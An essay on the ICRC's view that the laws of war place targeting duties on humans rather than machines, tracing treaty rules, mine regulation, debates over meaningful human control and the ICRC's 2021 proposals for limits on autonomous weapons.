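# The Red Cross view that the laws of war bind humans, not machines

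## The rules on attacks and the people they address, up to 2010

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people, not machines, must fulfil the duties that the laws of war place on attackers. In its view, software may find a target or guide a missile to it, but a human must judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgement.

The laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law (IHL), limit how the parties to a conflict may fight. They also protect people who are not fighting or have stopped, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded. They apply to both sides, whoever started the war. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, a basic tenet is that combatants' right to choose their weapons and tactics is limited. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 deal mostly with people in the enemy's hands. The main rules on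 attacks came later, in Additional Protocol I, a treaty on international armed conflicts that states adopted in June 1977.

The ICRC is a private organisation founded in Geneva in 1863. States have given it the public task of protecting the victims of war and promoting IHL. As part of that task, it publishes article-by-article commentaries on the treaties. Their purpose, according to *The updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention*, is to clarify the law through thorough research. Courts and military lawyers often cite them, but the commentaries do not bind states. States make IHL through treaties and their own practice, and a government may reject the ICRC's reading of an article.

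Governments' lawyers have quarrelled with the ICRC over Protocol I. The standard guide to that treaty is the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987), which is a scholarly work rather than an official one. Most of its contributors had sat in the ICRC's delegation at the conference that negotiated the treaty, so they knew the drafting first-hand but were not neutral about it. The American lawyers Hays Parks and John Murphy criticised both the Protocols and the book. Yves Sandoz, who had been the ICRC's director of international law for 16 years, defended them in a reply titled *Commentary*, while granting that they were far from perfect.

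A treaty binds only the states that join it. The vast majority have joined Protocol I, according to the ICRC, but the United States, Israel and India have not. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from a general practice that states accept as law. Michael Schmitt's *War, Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2006) reports that all three recognise many of the Protocol's provisions as custom. Sandoz held that nobody can simply declare the Protocols to be custom or not, because they partly restate old rules and partly create new ones. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack as custom, along with the definition of a military objective.

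### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol obliges the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military ones. Under Article 51, civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The same article bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be aimed at one. Combatants are also protected once they surrender or once wounds or unconsciousness leave them defenceless.

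Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank, a warship or a military radar contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, and a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there. Purpose means intended future use, as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

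This classification matters for machines because the hotel, unlike a warship, becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave, even though the building has not changed. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A sensor that measures shape would not distinguish the two groups, but a person who knew what was happening on that road might.

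Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for the comparison, and probably could not, since civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A commander may have to weigh the likely deaths of a family living next to a gun against the value of silencing it that afternoon. If the front moves the next day, silencing the same gun may be worth much less.

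The rule depends on what an attacker could expect when deciding to attack, so an attack that kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen is not unlawful for that reason alone. In December 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a test for such decisions in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This is stricter than asking what the attacker honestly believed, because an honest belief does not excuse careless use of information.

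Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Under Article 57, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The duty to cancel is difficult to apply to any weapon that acts by itself, because a person or a machine has to notice that the facts have changed.

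### Who has to make the judgement

Many of these provisions bind "the Parties to the conflict", which means states or organised armed groups. In its 2025 paper the ICRC points out that these are "abstract entities" that can apply the law only through human decisions and actions. Article 57(2) is more explicit, placing the duties to verify, to minimise harm and to refrain from disproportionate attacks on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

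Other wording in the Protocol also fits the view that its rules address people. Article 41 protects an enemy who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, and recognising someone is ordinarily something a person does. Articles 50 and 52 contain presumptions of civilian status that apply "in case of doubt", and doubt is a state of mind. Expecting harm and anticipating an advantage are also mental acts. The ICRC concludes from all this that the rules call for context-specific judgement, meaning a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful in its actual circumstances.

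It is less clear whether the texts require such a judgement or merely assume one. In 1977 only people could plan or decide on an attack, so the drafters' wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines. The wording also varies. The clause on cancelling attacks provides only that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" when the facts require it, without specifying who must act. The ICRC's own study of customary law, which matters most for states outside the Protocol, formulates the precautions as duties of "each party to the conflict" and does not mention those who plan or decide on attacks. The Galić test does refer to a person, but it is used to judge a human defendant after the event, and a reasonable person may well rely on instruments, as gunners have long relied on radar.

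In their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) trace the disagreement to two views of what IHL regulates. If it regulates only effects, armed forces may use any mixture of humans and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. If it also prescribes how people reach their decisions, people must make some evaluations themselves, however well a machine performs. They find that IHL gives no general answer about the type and degree of human involvement it requires.

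The ICRC's reading is better supported on who bears the duties than on how and when they must carry them out. A commander who tells a lieutenant to verify a target passes the task to another person whom the law binds and a court can punish. If the commander leaves it to a computer, no such person takes it on, so the duty stays with the commander. This is a strong reason to think that humans always bear the duties, but it does not show that they must carry out every part of the assessment themselves, or do so just before the weapon fires. A commander might argue that the decision to trust a well-tested machine was itself the required judgement. The 2025 paper leaves room for something close to this. It accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but insists that a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack.

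### Weapons that their victims set off

States had already dealt for decades with weapons that fire without anyone's command. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whether the ship is a cruiser or a ferry, and the sailor who laid it may be hundreds of miles away. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking neutral ships after the fighting ended. A convention adopted at The Hague in 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, and it required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. It also prohibited states from laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant shipping, and required them to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful vessels.

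The convention therefore accepted a weapon that exploded without anyone choosing the moment, and limited where and for how long it could do so. The rules on landmines began in the same way. In 1980 states concluded the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with protocols on particular weapons, and one of the first protocols covered mines and booby traps. Many governments soon judged that protocol too weak. A 1996 amendment added duties to fence and monitor minefields and limited how long some mines could stay active. Under its technical annex, at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days.

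Most states then decided that such limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines. The treaty they concluded in 1997 bans every mine designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ban does not cover an otherwise identical mine that a soldier sets off by remote command, or a mine designed to be set off by a vehicle. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions made a similar distinction. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and, among other conditions, can destroy and deactivate itself.

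Both sides of the later debate can draw on this history. It counts against any claim that IHL has always required a human decision at the moment of firing, because states regulated self-firing weapons for ninety years before they banned one large class of them, and they still permit others. But nearly every limit they chose helps keep the user's original judgement accurate. A mine that stops working after 30 days is less likely to outlast the battle it was laid for, and a fence keeps out people the user did not mean to kill. States based the 1997 ban on the indiscriminate harm that mines cause, not on a theory about who may decide to kill, but in practice it prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off and still allows those that a soldier sets off.

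Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, and the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* explains that a weapon may pass when used in one way and fail when used in another. The 1987 *Commentary* discusses the "automation of the battlefield" under this article. It warns that remote-controlled weapons and weapons connected to sensors in the field were leaving the soldier with a smaller and smaller role. It adds that electronic jamming, the obvious countermeasure, would make combat more indiscriminate, and that technology would destroy human beings if they let it master them. The passage derives no rule from these concerns, and the *Commentary* deals with the wording of Article 57 in a separate part.

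### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC uses the term for a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Boulanin and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definitions exclude drones that only navigate by themselves and missiles that lock on to a target their operator has already picked.

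The Phalanx, a warship's last defence against missiles, shows how such a weapon works. The US Navy began to install it in 1980. It combines a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. When the crew switches it to automatic mode, the radar searches the sky and the software compares whatever it detects with a target profile, the generalised set of sensor readings that triggers a strike. The profile of an incoming missile consists chiefly of its speed and direction of flight. If an object matches the profile, the gun fires. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, describes the general pattern in which a human decides to attack, and sensors and algorithms then carry out the decision. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, most air-defence systems of this kind run on simple rule-based software.

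The crew has decided to defend the ship but has not chosen what the gun will hit or exactly when it will fire. Any legal judgement made at activation has to cover everything that might match the profile until someone switches the system off, although lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. This is usually manageable at sea, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature, civilians are seldom close by, and an operator watches the system and can stop it. A weapon that searched a town for trucks full of soldiers would have none of these advantages.

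## 2011 to 2020: the view takes shape and its consequences are disputed

The ICRC first raised autonomous weapons publicly in 2011 and treated them largely as a programming problem. In a speech that September, its president, Jakob Kellenberger, said that a truly autonomous system would need artificial intelligence "capable of implementing IHL", and that creating it "may well prove impossible". *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro 2012) quotes him at length. By 2019 the ICRC held that only humans implement the law, so better programming could not shift the task of complying to a machine. This left open how much a person must know and decide before activating such a weapon.

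### The critical functions

In a 2011 report, the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as one that can learn or adapt its functioning to changing circumstances. No army had such a weapon at the time. The Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli still used this definition in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), where he described a technology that might arrive within twenty years.

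The ICRC moved away from that definition in March 2014, when it brought 21 states and 13 independent experts to Geneva. States had no agreed definition (ICRC, 2014). The ICRC defined these weapons by their "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets, rather than by the sophistication of their software. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it.

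The new definition brought weapons already in service into the debate, including the Phalanx, similar defences against rockets and mortars, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. It also moved attention from the machine's intelligence to the user's role. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), Kathleen Lawand called the central issue "the potential absence of human control over the critical functions".

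In 2014 the ICRC asked states to review such weapons thoroughly before using them, and from 2015 it also asked them to agree on limits. According to Article 36 (2016), the ICRC had concluded that states could not leave the fundamental questions solely to national reviews and should seek common ground on "where to fix the limits on autonomy". Without an agreed limit that bound them all, each government could apply its own idea of adequate control in its reviews.

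In March 2016 the ICRC held a second meeting, with 20 states, to compare these arguments with real weapons. Its report found that, as far as the ICRC knew, armed sentry guns still needed a human to authorise each attack remotely, even where they could identify targets themselves. The report also said that weapons whose software keeps learning in the field are difficult to review, because reviewers can approve only what they have tested and the software can change how the weapon works after the test.

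### A legal argument and an ethical one

The ICRC's legal argument is that the user of a weapon must be able to assess distinction, proportionality and precautions. A commander can order a gunner to hit one armoured vehicle at a particular street corner now. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon instead gives it a description such as "armoured vehicle", an area and a period of time, without knowing exactly which vehicle it will strike, or where or when. If the uncertainty is too great for the user to make the required assessments, the attack is unlawful. A smaller area, a shorter period or an emptier environment reduces the uncertainty, so the legal argument permits some autonomous weapons.

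The ICRC's ethical argument would apply even if every strike were lawful. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which the ICRC published after meeting independent experts in August 2017, raises three connected concerns: human agency in decisions to kill, moral responsibility for them, and the dignity of the people killed. A soldier may decide not to take a lawful shot, perhaps out of pity, but an autonomous weapon fires once it finds a match for its target profile. Someone can then explain what caused the death, but may be unable to say why that person had to die in those circumstances. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces them to objects.

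These concerns remain even when the machine becomes more accurate, and they are strongest for weapons aimed at people. The ICRC therefore thought they might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether, whereas its legal argument supported limits on use.

The dignity argument is the easier part of this case to challenge. A shell fired over the horizon also kills people whom the gunner never considered as individuals, and armies have fired such shells for more than a century. Sharkey (2018) accepts that the concept of dignity is ambiguous and that other weapons compromise it too. The paper advises opponents of autonomous weapons to draw on several kinds of objection. Supporters of the weapons say the number of deaths is what matters. The ICRC replies that any reduction in deaths depends on the circumstances in which the weapons are used, and that in 2018 the claim of such a reduction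 still lacked supporting evidence.

The Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899, connects the two arguments. Under it, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can be illegal solely for violating these principles. If so, the ethical argument is also a legal one. The ICRC noted the disagreement without relying on either answer.

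The ICRC's 2019 paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning separates the legal and ethical grounds for human control. On the legal side, the ICRC wrote that the rules of IHL "are addressed to humans", and that combatants cannot transfer their responsibility for the required judgements to a machine or an algorithm. It extended this argument from weapons to decision support systems, which is software that informs or recommends a targeting decision but leaves a person to make it. Combatants using this software must, in the ICRC's view, still be able to make the same judgements. The ICRC suggested that the software may have to work at "human speed", because someone who must approve a recommendation in seconds can hardly assess it.

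### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

The campaign group Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous armed robots in March 2012, in a statement that the ICRC reproduces in its casebook. In April 2013 the group responded to the British government's assurance that its weapons would always be under human control. It asked what that control would consist of and demanded "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which became the best-known phrase in the debate. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what the weapon is about to hit. Asaro had described such an operator a year earlier and concluded that this person "may be no better than an automaton".

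Governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". They first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, and Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reports that the phrase was the main point of common ground. Its vagueness probably helped, since delegations could support it without agreeing on what a commander would have to do.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

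- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A weapon sent to attack troops in a hotel would fail the tracking condition if it struck after the troops had left and guests had returned, because it had not responded to the change. It would fail the tracing condition if its operator did not understand how it recognised troops and nobody else could answer for what it did.

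Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, so an autonomous weapon could in principle meet both. A crewed weapon could also fail both. This makes the account more precise than the slogan, but it is a theory of moral responsibility and cannot show what IHL requires. *Filling the Empty Box*, a more legal treatment published by the European Society of International Law, points out that a war crime needs a mental element. If a machine chose the target, prosecutors may find nobody who had the necessary intent or knowledge.

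The United States preferred a different formula. A Department of Defense directive of November 2012 required weapon designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It let crews use supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development, and senior approval again before fielding.

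In a paper for the CCW in August 2018, the United States explained why it preferred judgment to control. An operator may control every function of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, for example by reflexively approving each strike it recommends. A person may also carry out a considered decision better by leaving part of the work to a computer. The United States also argued that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon and every kind of battle, which is why it chose the word "appropriate".

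The first of these points is sound, and Article 36 had the same worry about a person who merely presses a button. But the directive's word "appropriate" sets no minimum. Even Sassòli, a careful reader, took the directive to mean that producers may not program machines to make final decisions about targets, although it expressly permitted some weapons that make them.

### The guiding principles of 2019

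A group of government experts under the CCW agreed on ten principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the treaty's members endorsed them all that November. The principles are not legally binding. They confirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also provide that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.

The principles do not specify how much a person must do, or when. The eleventh provides that interaction between humans and machines, which "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with the law. One government can read this as requiring a supervisor during the attack, while another can count careful design and testing towards meeting it. The principles mention a "responsible chain of human command and control" but do not require human control of the weapon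 itself.

In March 2019 the ICRC told delegates that they had agreed to retain "human responsibility – or control –" over weapons and the use of force, but the principle mentioned only responsibility. A commander can be responsible for an attack he had very little control over, and the ICRC wanted to prevent that. Governments were still weighing a treaty against a political declaration, and Trumbull (2020) argued in *Autonomous Weapons* that existing law could be sufficient.

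### Can a person judge in advance?

The American position starts from the same premise as the ICRC's. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. From this the department concludes that a person must be able to use a weapon lawfully, but the weapon does not need to be able to make legal determinations itself. The person remains bound by proportionality, and the duty to take precautions may be greater when the weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that distinction is a rule about how people use weapons.

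In a 2019 paper for the CCW, the United States applied this reasoning to weapons that strike targets their commander did not know about when activating them. It argued that people may meet their duties by using autonomous functions, provided they have good reason to expect lawful results. The ICRC concludes from the same premise that the user must be able to make a context-specific judgement about the attack. They disagree about how specific that judgement has to be.

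In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, gave the fullest account of how someone could judge beforehand. They accepted that proportionality, precautions and doubt all call for subjective decisions, and that machines were unlikely to make them in the foreseeable future. They argued that humans still make these decisions, only earlier.

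A person first decides how much civilian harm would be acceptable in destroying, say, a tank, and programs that limit into the weapon as a number. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The weapon then holds its fire, or prompts an operator for guidance, whenever it calculates that a strike would exceed the limit. The most important decision is the commander's order to send the weapon into battle. The commander has to know the weapon's range, blast radius and programmed values, and if the values do not suit the place, must adjust them or leave the weapon behind. A court would judge whether the decision to send it was reasonable.

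Schmitt and Thurnher themselves identify time as the weak point. A commander may have studied how civilians move through an area, but those patterns change. The longer the weapon operates after someone last set its values, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it becomes. Military advantage also shifts with the battle, so the fixed number must be very cautious or someone must be able to change it. Their argument works well for a weapon that searches a stretch of desert for twenty minutes, but it is much weaker for one that roams a city for a week.

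Sassòli reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He denies that targeting decisions involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. If the criteria are objective, humans can set them and a machine can apply them. He sets demanding conditions. The machine must be able to perceive the information that the law makes relevant, and its makers must ensure that it does nothing they did not want. Someone must constantly update it on the military advantage of possible targets. States would also have to clarify the accountability of producers and programmers, agree on how to compare machines with humans, and rethink which precautions are feasible.

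Enemy jamming makes the necessary updates hard to deliver, and it is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. The claim about value judgements is also contestable, because software can count the people near a gun but somebody still has to decide how many deaths are too many. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) considered this weighing a moral judgement that humans must validate. Article 36 argued in 2019 that even distinction requires value judgements, so detecting a firearm, even when combined with data on clothing and gestures, would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target.

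Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argues that IHL already requires human judgement in each killing. His main example is a civilian who may have lost protection by joining the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, an attacker must ask whether the civilian's act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Answering these questions requires understanding intentions and the social setting. Asaro concludes that the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, which a machine does not fulfil by sorting people correctly. In his view, a commander may delegate this duty only to another responsible human.

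Asaro argues that if software identifies civilians better than soldiers do, armies should give it to soldiers as an adviser and need not let it fire. Schmitt and Thurnher raise a problem for this proposal when they discuss why armies will want autonomy. An enemy may jam the link to the operator, or combat may become too fast for people to follow, and then no one can act on the advice. Asaro would reply that a person who has no time to deliberate is not exercising judgement, and that designing weapons to create that situation is itself irresponsible.

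Asaro's position is harder to defend as an account of existing law than Schmitt and Thurnher's. He calls the requirement "implicit" and wants a treaty to make it explicit, though he accepts that negotiators might debate exemptions for missile defences and other borderline cases. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by another ICRAC campaigner, went further and presented human control as a new principle, not necessarily derivable from existing law. Schmitt and Thurnher's account fits the weapons that states already use, but it relies on commanders to recognise when a weapon is operating beyond their judgement and gives them no fixed limit to check against.

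### Machines as combatants

Some scholars doubted whether autonomous weapon systems should be classed as weapons. In 2012 the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argued that a capacity for autonomous decisions pushes these systems towards the edge of what counts as a combatant. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), Rebecca Crootof compared them with weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. She found every comparison misleading, because calling the systems weapons understates their capacity for independent action and the other comparisons exaggerate it. She concluded that states need new law.

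The ICRC's view rules out treating a machine as a combatant. If a machine were one, its commander could claim to have handed it duties that the ICRC says stay with people. A machine could also be compared to a legal agent, whose acts count as those of the person it serves. That comparison is less troubling if it only attributes the machine's acts to people, but it conflicts with the ICRC's view if it also lets the machine exercise judgement for them. The CCW states similarly agreed in their guiding principles not to anthropomorphise these technologies when making policy.

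### From a principle to practical controls

The ICRC never adopted Asaro's rule that a human must decide on each use of force. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, it accepted that someone could judge an attack before activating the weapon, but it was far more doubtful about how often that judgement would remain valid. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) drew on civilian experience with autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars. It distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how well its performance in a particular situation can be foreseen. A weapon that rarely breaks down can still surprise its user, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning makes a weapon harder to predict when even the developers cannot explain how the system reaches a result.

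Supervision helps only if the operator understands the situation, has time to act and can stop the weapon. Even then, people tend to trust the machine too much or shift moral responsibility onto it. The ICRC therefore doubted that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) responded to these concerns with *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), which proposed combining limits on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people work with it. For example, a navy might allow a gun to fire only at incoming missiles and only for a short period, use it only where no civilian aircraft are flying, and keep an operator ready to switch it off. Each measure makes the weapon more likely to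 do what its user expects. The report offered these controls as a basis for international rules but did not specify how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may search.

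## The 2021 position: the argument and the proposed limits

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It had called for international limits since 2015 but had left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practices. Its president, Peter Maurer, announced the change to diplomats in an online briefing, and the ICRC (2021) set out its reasons in a background paper.

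The ICRC doubted that armed forces would stay as cautious as they were. They mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, for short periods, away from civilians and under supervision. But many remote-controlled weapons could already find and track targets, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would let them fire by themselves. In his speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer recalled that states had adopted rules on new weapons before, sometimes preventively. His examples were exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers more than a century later.

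The ICRC holds that IHL already requires human judgement, but it still wants a treaty because new rules would clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and would add to it where ethical concerns go further. It also feared that, without such rules, military practice would erode the protections people already have. Opponents can argue that, by asking for new law, the ICRC concedes that the old law is unclear. The ICRC did concede something like this, writing that existing rules "do not hold all the answers".

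### The argument in four steps

According to the ICRC, the rules on attacks "must be fulfilled by the users" of an autonomous weapon, "not by the weapon itself". The reasoning that leads from this sentence to the proposed limits has four steps:

1. People bear the duties that IHL places on attackers.
2. To fulfil these duties, a person must judge whether a particular attack is lawful.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.
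4. The user can therefore make this judgement only if the weapon's targets, area, duration and surroundings are tightly limited.

Step 1 forbids nothing by itself. Somebody always activates the weapon, so a commander who releases one over a city for a month bears the duties just as much as a soldier who aims a rifle. The United States accepts this step but draws much more permissive conclusions from it. A draft that the Belgian chair of the CCW talks circulated in August 2021 had a similar weakness. It rejected weapons designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021) that merely activating a weapon could be enough to bring it within such a framework, so the draft would exclude almost nothing that an army might plausibly build.

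Step 2 is more controversial. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that Austria, Brazil and the ICRC said at the 2021 talks that IHL demands value judgements which people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could improve compliance. They are right about the wording, since Article 57 places duties on people without prescribing how they must decide. Step 2 also depends on what counts as one attack. If a week of strikes across a province is a single attack, a very general judgement might cover it.

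Step 3 follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon, so critics accept it but dispute its importance. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, made the fullest challenge in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The ICRC had argued in 2018 that a user who does not pick the target does not apply their intent to each specific attack. Heller replied that the same criticism would apply to weapons and tactics that armed forces have used for decades without ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter fires it at a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War recognised the sound of Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at any that came close. Soldiers also use barrage fire, which covers an area instead of aiming at a chosen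 target.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), two critics of autonomous weapons, argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that the torpedo and the mine are poor comparisons because the weapons that worry them use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. They add that soldiers who fire into an area understand what it means to kill someone, even if they do not know whom they are killing.

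Heller's examples show that IHL cannot require an attacker to know every individual target. They weaken the ICRC's legal argument less, because it allows for general targets if other things are fixed. An officer who orders barrage fire chooses the place and the time. The torpedo attacks submarines, which are military objectives by nature, in water where there are usually few civilians. The mine also attacks only submarines, but it is harder for the ICRC to accommodate because a long time may pass before a target arrives.

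Step 4 deals with judgements that go out of date, the weak point that Schmitt and Thurnher had also identified. According to the ICRC, this is more likely when a target's legal status can change quickly, the attack lasts longer, the area is larger, there are more strikes or the surroundings are busier. Limits on all of these help the user to be "reasonably certain upon launching the attack" that it will be lawful. This reasoning is convincing as a general rule, but it does not show after how many hours or over how many square kilometres a person's judgement fails, so it supports having limits more strongly than it supports any particular limit.

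### Two bans and four kinds of limit

The ICRC's first recommendation was to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The proposed ban rests mainly on the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons, since users who cannot reasonably foresee what will trigger a strike can neither direct the weapon at a military objective nor limit its effects. The ICRC was especially concerned about machine learning, for reasons it had given in earlier reports. Since every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable to its user, the ban's effect would depend on how states interpreted "sufficiently".

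The ICRC's second proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, rests on both ethics and law. Ethically, the ICRC objected to the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity that it had described in 2018 and now called "death by algorithm". Legally, a person's protection often depends on conduct, such as surrendering or joining the fighting, which is difficult to capture in a target profile and can change within moments. The ICRC found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is not a claim that existing law already bans them all, so the proposed treaty would go further than current law. The ICRC cited the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

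The legal ground explains where the ICRC drew the line better than the ethical ground does. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a person on foot may be a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. The ethical ground does not fully explain the line, because Maurer named tanks among the typically military objects that autonomous weapons might still attack. Tanks usually have crews, so these attacks also lead to the deaths of people whom nobody individually chose to kill.

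The ICRC also argued that this ban reflected current practice, writing that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. Shortly before the ICRC's announcement, a United Nations report on the war in Libya had become widely available. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the report's account of fighting in March 2020, in which drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The weapons' programming allowed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The passage suggests that the practice on which the ICRC relied might not last, though it does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and attacked a person by itself.

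For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended a combination of four kinds of binding limit:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles or warships.
- **Duration, area and scale:** how long the weapon may operate, how far it may range and how many strikes it may carry out.
- **Situations:** for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
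- **Human supervision:** people must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

These limits are based mainly on law, since each helps a person judge the attack or stop it when the facts change. They also have an ethical purpose, because a weapon aimed at objects can still kill people nearby. The ICRC took them from existing practice, including fences and exclusion zones that keep civilians away. It gave examples rather than figures and left the details to states.

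### Could machines comply better than people?

The ICRC rejected the argument, often made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that machines will comply with IHL better than people do. It replied that people use the weapons in either case, so the comparison should be between the consequences of using weapons whose targets people choose and weapons whose targets they do not specifically choose. It argued that giving up the choice makes every existing difficulty worse, since the user knows less about what the weapon will hit. Armies could still use new technology to improve the precision of weapons that people aim.

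This reply fits well with the view that people bear the duties, but the ICRC supported its prediction with reasoning rather than casualty data. A user who gives up the choice of target knows less, but the weapon does not panic or tire. Reasoning alone cannot establish which of these matters more in a given battle.

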